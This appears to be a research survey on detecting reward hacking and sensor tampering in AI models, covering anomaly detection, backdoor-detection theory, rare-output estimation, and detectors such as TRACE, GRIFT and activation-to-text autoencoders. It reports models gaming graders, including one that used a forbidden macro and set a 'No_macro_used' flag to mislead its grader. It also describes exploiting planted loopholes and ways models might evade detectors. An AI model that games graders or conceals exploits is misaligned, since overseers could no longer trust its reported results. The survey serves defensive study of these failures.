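In Christiano's example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. But the model would also predict a picture of a diamond if a robber were going to swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. Someone who used the model to choose a plan for protecting the diamond might therefore choose one that only makes the diamond look safe on camera.

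Normally, the picture of the diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement as it was.

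More formally, let f(x) be a score for the model's output on input x, let D be the trusted data, and let E[f] be the average score on D. For a new input x*, the question is how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the factors that explain why scores vary on D. Suppose a coding model averages 60 points on trusted tasks, and its scores vary mainly with how precisely it locates the bug. A new program scores 95. If precise location of the bug accounts for 33 of the extra 35 points, the success is normal. If it accounts for only 5, the other 30 need a different explanation, and the detector should flag the program. To compare many samples from one prompt, x would have to include the random choices made during sampling, because the prompt is always the same.

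In Neyman's version, the score is the reward. The detector has to determine whether the model gets a high reward on x* for the same reasons it gets its rewards on D, where it does exactly what its developers want.

### Why unusual activations are not enough

A simpler detector would flag any output whose activations look unlike those on D. Neyman points out that such a detector usually treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the output far more than others, and that it may miss differences that depend on a combination of activations.

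For example, suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on trusted data. If the four allowed combinations are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. An exploit that sets all three to −1 makes the product −1. But each value and each pair of values is common on trusted data, so a detector that relies on averages and correlations would not flag it.

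ARC hopes to find the features that matter with a *heuristic argument*, a formal explanation that doesn't amount to a proof. Such an argument treats parts of a computation as independent until someone points out a connection. If two checks each pass 10% of the time, the estimate for both passing is 1%. If someone points out that they read the same variable and always agree, the estimate rises to 10%.

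Neyman's proposed detector would first search for a heuristic argument that explains the model's good performance on D. It would then use only the features in that argument to predict the reward on x*. If the predicted reward is high, the model probably succeeded for the usual reasons. If the predicted reward is low but the actual reward is high, the detector flags the output. In the example with three activations, the argument would need to include their product.

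The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm, not a person, would use it. Attribution graphs have a different aim, since researchers interpret them by eye.

### Rare reasons and new reasons

Some successes in the trusted data D may come from tampering, so a full explanation of those successes might include tampering. Christiano suggests choosing a number ε larger than the share of trusted successes that could have a bad cause. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted successes is then "plausibly good". The detector flags a new success if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

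Suppose three separate reasons account for 90%, 9% and 1% of trusted successes, and ε is 2%. A plausibly good set must include the two common reasons but can leave out the rare one. The detector would therefore accept successes that happen for either common reason and flag those that happen for the rare one.

The method fails if 50 legitimate reasons each account for 2% of successes. If any one is left out, the other 49 still explain 98%, so the detector would flag every success. A smaller ε would fix this, but only if the developers could be sure tampering was even rarer.

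Good behaviour that never appeared in D is a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, the detector might flag both a clever defence against a robber and tampering with the cameras. The diagonal-matrix optimisation in *CUDA-L1* might look anomalous if no trusted program had used anything like it.

Christiano's possible remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate could agree because a guard stopped the robber and the diamond is still there, or because the robber tampered with both. The detector would look for where the causes of the two readings first meet, and accept new causes as long as they affect the readings by keeping the diamond safe. ARC has not turned this into a working method.

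### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Two mechanisms might also be clearly different but take too much computation to tell apart. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano's best candidate for such a case is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a, where a is a randomly chosen whole number below n.

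Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a. A *Carmichael number* isn't prime but passes for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. If n is prime, the only such p is n itself, and n − 1 obviously divides n − 1. For 561, the three values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them divide 560:

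560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

The number 561 is the product of the primes 3, 11 and 17. If one of these primes, p, does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, by Fermat's little theorem. Since 560 is a multiple of p − 1 for all three primes, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, so a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If p does divide a, both remainders are zero. So a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by 3, by 11 or by 17, and therefore when divided by 561. The prime passes because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes because subtracting 1 from any of its prime factors gives a divisor of 560.

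Carmichael numbers are rare. There are 7 below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a number in that range that passes for every a is almost certainly prime. But suppose a search also requires the number to be greater than 2 and to be the sum of two positive cubes. No prime qualifies, because

a³ + b³ = (a + b)(a² − ab + b²)

The Carmichael number 1729 qualifies, since it equals 12³ + 1³. Any number this search found would be composite, even though the test is nearly always right on ordinary numbers. A less extreme requirement has a similar effect. If some property were 1,000 times as common among Carmichael numbers as among primes, Carmichael numbers would make up about 85% of the passing numbers below 10,000 that had it. Similarly, when a coding task is very hard to solve honestly but easy to cheat on, most of the programs that pass can be exploits.

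Better tests can quickly tell primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test checks square roots along the way. With a = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, while 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 (that is, 560) could do that, so 561 can't be prime. Another test, a randomised version of AKS, compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ, where X is a variable. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore aren't an example of mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart, and Christiano knew of none.

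But a quick test may exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they first found quick ways to tell primes from Carmichael numbers in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a better one. A neural network could likewise learn to predict success before anyone could train a detector to separate honest successes from tampering. In the original 2022 post, Christiano guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

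If no efficient test can tell the mechanisms apart, better interpretability tools won't help, because the network's activations would contain no usable sign of the difference. Christiano suggests instead making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task. For a coding model, that would mean better tests. It's also possible that a model must represent the difference in order to tamper deliberately, in which case a detector could look for that representation.

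### Planted backdoors

There are proofs for a related problem, detecting *backdoors*. A backdoor makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
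2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class of functions. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full and has to say which case it is.

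The trigger must be random. If attackers could choose it before choosing f, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and produce f* by removing it. The defender could not then tell the original from the altered version.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, but against the best attacker no defender can exceed 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor can affect one input in a thousand, the defender can do little better than guessing against the best attacker.

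The winning strategy takes random samples of the function's behaviour, each small enough that it rarely includes an altered input. From each sample it predicts what a normal function would output on the given input, and it reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, when ε is small enough:

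| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win reliably? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples | Yes | The standard definition of efficient (PAC) learning |
| Some classes that no algorithm can efficiently learn | Yes | All programs can consult a shared random function |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Yes, in about the time needed to run the tree once | All inputs are equally likely |
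| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No | One-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

A one-way function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles a program so that, given two programs of the same size and behavior, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. An attacker with both tools can change a circuit's answer on a single input, and no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than chance. Training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but a trained network may still be too hard to interpret for a detector to work.

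If the defender had the secret key that the attacker used to build the original circuit, they could easily find the trigger. Knowing how a model was built can therefore make detection much easier. Partly for this reason, ARC hopes to record new structure in a network as training creates it instead of analysing only the finished weights.

The defence for decision trees is the closest of these results to mechanistic anomaly detection, because it depends on how the function reached its answer. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, which gives the answer. To change the answer on only a few inputs, an attacker needs a very long path, so the defender rejects any input that follows one. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints and the defender accepts a 1% error rate. The defender then rejects any input whose endpoint receives at most one input in 100,000,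 which means a path of at least 17 different questions. Together, these endpoints receive at most 1% of ordinary inputs. The guarantee covers backdoors that affect fewer than one input in ten billion.

Checking whether each step of a computation is unusual doesn't work for every kind of function. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored Boolean formula in which every gate (a single AND or OR) receives only common input patterns, even when the backdoor is triggered. Each of these patterns occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for only two of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A detector for neural networks might also have to find a way to rewrite the computation that exposes the unusual part.

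These guarantees don't carry over easily to reward hacking. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the general bound covers only extremely rare backdoors. A hack that appears in 1% of outputs is far too common for the bound to apply. The game also picks its trigger at random, and training doesn't pick exploits that way. But the impossibility result concerns the worst case, so a detector could still succeed on the exploits that training produces.

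### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, criticised the programme in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). His most basic objection is that nobody knows what the detection algorithm would look like, which also makes other disagreements hard to settle. For example, he expected a detector to raise false alarms constantly, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations.

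In one such situation, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. The AI has done its job honestly, but Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this case and exclude tampering.

ARC's possible answer was that half-finished tampering looks inconsistent. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan may make the diamond disappear, but all the cameras will show that it has gone. If the plan was to tamper with the cameras, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but gives several ways it could fail. The AI could hire people to do the tampering, so that the plan no longer has separate steps for each camera. An honest AI might also be defending the cameras against a robber, and deleting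 half of its defence would produce the same inconsistent pictures.

ARC also studied an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from what the slow model would give, and the detector has to flag it without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic about even this version. A strong chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search.

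Another objection concerns models that behave well in training only to gain power later. When such a model turns on its developers, it is arguably acting for the same reason as before, which is to gain power. The same difficulty arises with a reward-seeking model that does honest work on trusted tasks because that earns reward, and later cheats for the same reason. A broad description of the model's reasons covers both behaviors. A narrower description would separate them but would also produce more false alarms.

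The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now accepts much of the basic objection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan and mostly on hold.

### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

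ARC has turned to estimating how often a network produces some rare output, a problem with a clearer measure of success. Sampling is a poor way to do this, because an output that appears once in a billion runs will probably not appear in a million.

Knowing the network's structure can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately would take only about three million.

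ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any type of network, a mechanistic algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling in the same computing time, if it is also given a short explanation of the network's structure. *Mechanistic* roughly means that the algorithm does not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network returns 1 on 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0 on the rest. Sampling would estimate the overall average as 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ.

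*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed random inputs. The algorithm starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network. The summary consists of *cumulants*, which include averages, variances, correlations and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution.

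For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is n times faster apart from constant factors. The proof applies when ε is at most about 1/n and the activation functions are polynomials.

In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and the more common ReLU activation function, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code.

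The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is useless for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

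If this worked for a trained model, developers could estimate how often its reward would pass a very high threshold without waiting for examples. To find what share of those cases comes from exploits, researchers would also need to separate the contributions of different mechanisms, which is the unsolved part of anomaly detection.

The algorithm is still far from working on trained language models. It works on wide random networks because their activations are close to normally distributed, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), training can make particular high-order terms much more important, and the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track. Language models also have attention layers, and their inputs are text instead of random numbers with a known distribution.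 They generate thousands of tokens, each of which affects the ones after it.

Earlier tests on real language models were less successful. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi notes that ARC's first method, which assumed independence, did worse than *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output. An ARC talk of the same title reports that methods using the network's internals still beat ordinary sampling.

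Matolcsi also doubts that the approach can handle realistic questions. One example is how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could produce such an output in so many unlikely ways that adding up their probabilities seems hopeless. Correlations in real inputs are another difficulty. If a model fails only on prompts with three rare properties, and those properties tend to occur together, multiplying their frequencies could badly underestimate how often the model fails.

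In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who leads ARC, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include automatically explaining the behaviour of trained models, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

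## How well can high-reward outputs be screened today?

A developer who samples many programs and keeps the highest-scoring one would like to discard any that exploited the grader. Researchers have built detectors that catch some exploits, mostly ones they planted themselves. A detector's usefulness depends equally on its error rates and on how common exploits are among the outputs that pass the grader.

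### What a detector's error rates mean in practice

Suppose a detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes. In the earlier pass/fail example, exploits made up about 2.5% of passes on an easy task and 91% on a hard one. With 1,000 passes from each task, the detector would do the following:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits among the 1,000 passes | 25 | 910 |
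| Exploits flagged | about 22 | 819 |
| Honest passes flagged | about 49 | about 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | over 99% |
| Share of unflagged passes that are exploits | 0.3% | 52% |

On the easy task, about two-thirds of the detector's flags are wrong, but almost all of the unflagged programs are honest. On the hard task, nearly every flag is right, but about half of the unflagged programs are still exploits. To reduce that share to 5%, the detector would have to catch 99.5% of the exploits.

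If the model attempts each task equally often, exploits are only about 0.5% of all unflagged passes, so the average again hides the problem on the hard task.

Even an imperfect detector helps a lot with best-of-n, though. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs were exploits with scores from N(2,1), an exploit won best-of-1,000 about 65% of the time. If the developer discarded flagged outputs before picking the winner, the exploits' win rate would fall to about 11%. This assumes the detector catches high-scoring exploits at least as often as low-scoring ones.

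### Looking for unusual activations

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compares many detectors that flag activations unlike those on trusted examples. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others.

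The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the "correct" names. They then had to recognise the faulty rule on hard questions with names they had not seen. One common scoring rule was the *Mahalanobis distance*,

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where h is the new activation vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary. Other detectors used sparse autoencoder features, or estimated how much each attention head affected the answer.

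The best detector without access to test data had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. A detector that could also use unlabelled test data reached 0.94 and 0.79. If the scores of normal and anomalous answers are both normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 43% of anomalies when it wrongly flags 5% of normal answers. The hypothetical detector in the table above would have an AUROC of about 0.98.

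Results also varied widely between tasks. These figures are averages over all the detectors:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 (faulty rule not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors. On three tasks, including the one about hemispheres, Llama never properly learned to use the faulty rule, so there was no anomaly to find. On the population task, the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, which could mislead any detector trained on easy questions. Neither problem applies to Llama on the sentiment task, where detectors still did little better than guessing.

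Using several detectors at once may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance had a correlation of 0.99 with that of a detector that counted newly active sparse autoencoder features. The correlation was lower, at 0.60, for detectors based on attention heads, but simply combining them with activations brought no improvement.

The detectors did about as well on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer. This is encouraging because those answers resemble outputs that have equal reward but different causes. But the detectors may have been recognising the type of name in the prompt, which would not help them distinguish samples drawn from a single prompt. They scored higher on most tasks in an earlier version with only one name for each behaviour, which suggests that they had partly relied on the name.

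### Cutting the reasoning short

Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than doing the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this into a test called TRACE, which measures how early in its written reasoning a model could already have earned the reward:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
2. Force the model to answer at each point. For maths problems, the researchers sampled five answers per cut and averaged their rewards.
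3. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

If forced answers get an average reward of 0.9 wherever the reasoning is cut off, the area is 0.9. If they average 0.1 for cuts in the first nine-tenths of the reasoning and 0.9 for cuts in the last tenth, the area is 0.18. TRACE flags an output if its area exceeds the average area for the model before reward training.

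The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. To label hacks that used the disguised answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

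On maths problems with the answer in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that monitored the reasoning. On code problems with a solution in the prompt, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also helped to find a loophole that the searcher didn't know about. A language model given two groups of outputs, divided by TRACE score, identified the problem number as the cause, but it could not do so when the groups were based on the reasoning monitor.

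TRACE measures effort, so it can mistake other kinds of easy success for hacking. A model might guess a multiple-choice answer immediately, or write long reasoning for a problem it has already solved. Such false positives may become more common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Honest answers from such a model could earn the reward early and look like hacks.

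Exploits that take a lot of work cause the opposite error. If a coding agent hard-codes the test values only after a long honest attempt, TRACE would probably score the run as honest.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues look for hacks in the update that an output would cause if the model trained on it. Their method, GRIFT, represents this update as a short list of numbers called a *gradient fingerprint*:

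1. Pick the five layers where the model's activations change most from one layer to the next, and attach small adapters to them.
2. Calculate the gradient of the adapter weights for the output y given prompt x. This is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make y more or less likely.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to shorten it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1.
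4. Divide the fingerprints of many outputs into two clusters.
5. Have an expert read 16 typical outputs from each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks. The researchers used a strong language model as the expert.

An output's score depends on its distances to the two cluster centres. If d⁺ is the squared distance to the honest centre and d⁻ the squared distance to the hacking centre, the score is

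S = e^(−d⁻) / (e^(−d⁺) + e^(−d⁻))

so it approaches 1 as the output gets closer to the hacks than to the honest work.

The researchers compared GRIFT with TRACE and with a language model that read the reasoning. They used maths and code tasks with answers in the prompt, and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. On both code and logic, F1 scores were about 80% for GRIFT and 60% for TRACE. The language model scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. On maths, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, where TRACE scored at most 53%. This is consistent with the near-perfect result that Wang, Joshi and colleagues reported for TRACE on maths, because they began measuring only after the hacking model had overtaken an honest one in reward.

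GRIFT also outperformed clustering on activations from the same layers at most checkpoints, and it usually outperformed even a classifier trained on labelled activations. The gradients therefore seem to contain information that simple methods based on activations don't capture.

The researchers then used the detectors to clean training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers, kept the correct ones that a detector classified as honest, and fine-tuned the model on those. The table gives accuracy on the real task, so maths and code answers that depended on the hint don't count.

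| What happened after the early stop | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| More reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

GRIFT gave the best result on all three tasks, but models trained without loopholes reached 48.4% on maths and 36.5% on code. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to hack in ways that the detector misses.

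GRIFT works worst when almost every output is a hack. Its F1 score fell once hacks exceeded 90% of outputs, because its clustering method tends to make clusters of similar size and so puts many hacks in the "honest" one. The hard task in the first table, with 91% exploits, falls in this range. Even at lower rates, only 55–59% of the outputs in the honest cluster on code were honest by the wrong-hint test, although the language model acting as the expert had judged 94–100% of its sample to be honest.

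GRIFT may also be detecting hard problems or lucky guesses rather than the exploit. On maths and code, an answer counted as honest if the model still solved the problem when given a wrong hint. Honest answers therefore came mainly from problems that were easy for the model and hacks from harder ones, so a detector could do well by recognising difficulty. On the logic questions, GPT-5 labelled an answer a hack if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and many of these answers were probably lucky guesses.

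### Turning activations into text

TRACE and GRIFT each produce a score, which doesn't explain what the model did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead translate activations into English. They train two copies of the model together. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. The first copy gets more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

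Anthropic used these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit its models before release. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using a macro. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The NLA descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about a grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about this.

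In a causal test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 much the same conflict that o3 had faced, between a request for an odd number and a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited a description of the model's activations to say that even numbers earned a penalty. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between the two. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear on Anthropic's public service.

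NLAs also helped in a harder audit. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit invented flaws in reward models, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An auditing agent with an NLA could discover that the model internally represented its behavior as exploiting reward-model biases, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the audited model, so its output may have reflected information retained from the documents as well as the activations.

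The descriptions often contain errors. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description contained the false claim that the text mentioned a specific chronicle. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for claims about the input text. They recommend using other methods to test claims about what the model was "thinking", because those cannot be checked against the text.

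The descriptions can also miss relevant information. On a test where the model could blackmail someone, signs that it suspected it was being tested appeared less often in the NLA descriptions than in the model's own writing. The researchers had examined only 50 random tokens from each long response. If a relevant thought appears at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it about 60% of the time. Describing every token is rarely practical, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The descriptions also depend on the layer. In the audit of the reward-model exploiter, those from an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias.

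Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey judged in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

### A direct test of the highest-scoring outputs

The detectors above try to separate hacks or faulty reasoning from honest work. To find out whether top outputs have an unusual cause, researchers could begin with the rewards instead:

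1. Choose several hundred prompts with a graded reward, and sample 1,000 outputs for each from one model with fixed weights.
2. Group the outputs by reward within each prompt, for example into the top 1%, the next 9% and the middle half.
3. Match the groups for length, and give every prompt the same weight in each group. Difficulty is then the same across groups, which it was not in the GRIFT experiments.
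4. Compare activations between groups at fixed points in the outputs. Train any classifier on half of the prompts and test it on the rest, so that it can't succeed by memorising what a good answer to a particular prompt looks like.
5. Suppress the suspected mechanism midway through each output and compare new endings with and without suppression, as in the test proposed earlier for the grader representation. Repeat this with a random direction of the same strength.

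A successful classifier in step 4 would not be enough to show a separate mechanism, because top outputs contain more correct work and the classifier might only be detecting that the attempt is going well. The pattern across groups would be more informative. If the internal difference grows steadily from the middle half to the top 1%, the top outputs probably come from the same computation working better. A feature that is common in the top 1% but nearly absent from the next 9% would be a better candidate for a separate mechanism.

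In step 5, researchers would then test whether the top outputs depend on that feature. If suppressing it lowers the reward of the top group alone, the feature probably contributes something specific to those outputs. Researchers would need to account for low-scoring outputs having fewer points to lose. Suppose the top programs score 95 and the middling ones 20, and suppression damages a skill that both need, lowering each group's score by a fifth. The top group loses 19 points and the middle group only 4, although both depended on the skill equally.

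Average losses can also be misleading. If a tenth of the top programs are exploits and suppression reduces their scores to zero, the group's average falls by about 10%, the same as if every program got 10% worse. Researchers should therefore look at how the losses are distributed. A few total failures among unaffected programs would suggest that the top group contains two strategies.

The closest existing experiment is the wrong-hint check, in which researchers remove a suspected cause and measure whether the reward drops. But they change the prompt instead of the network, and the check works only if they already know where the hint is.

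Before interpreting the top outputs, researchers would have to find out how many deserve their scores. Selecting for high reward favours outputs that the grader overrates, so grading errors are more common among the top outputs. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are excellent, and the grader gives its highest score to all of them and to 0.5% of the others. About five in six of the top outputs would then be mistakes. Keeping only those that also got the highest score from a second grader with the same error rate would reduce the share of mistakes to about 2%, but only if the two graders made independent errors. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so researchers should check some top outputs by hand or with hidden tests.

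### Finding enough rare outputs

If an unusual mechanism produces one in every 10,000 outputs, a set of 1,000 samples per prompt will usually contain none of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem with harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

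They reduced the number of samples needed with importance sampling, drawing outputs from an altered model that produces the rare behaviour more often and then correcting for the difference. Let p be the original model, q the altered one, and h(x) a judge that returns 1 if output x has the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The probability of the behaviour under the original model is

P = E_q[h(x) · p(x)/q(x)]

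The ratio p(x)/q(x) gives little weight to outputs that the altered model produces much more often than the original model does. For example, if 100 of 500 outputs from the altered model have the behaviour, and those 100 have an average weight of 1/2,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues made the altered model by steering the original towards harmful answers. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

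The weights become unstable if the two models differ too much. If the altered model makes every token of an output just 1% more likely, a 1,000-token output gets a weight of about 1/21,000. The researchers therefore blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first part of the answer. They tested the method only on single answers from models that don't write out long reasoning, so a coding agent's long runs would be a harder case.

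Researchers could apply the method to high rewards by replacing the judge of harm with a check that the reward exceeds a threshold. They could then run each rare output through the original model and record the activations it would have had while writing that text. This would keep them from mistaking the effects of steering for the mechanism they want to study.

The choice of steering direction would affect what researchers find. If they steered towards a known exploit, they would collect many examples of it but might miss a different one, and their estimate could be far too low without any warning. Using several altered models and keeping a large sample from the unaltered model for comparison would be safer.

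They would also need many prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword one harmful request to Phi-4, without trying to trick it. The estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. If exploits are as sensitive to wording, a model's top outputs could include almost none for one version of a task and many for another.
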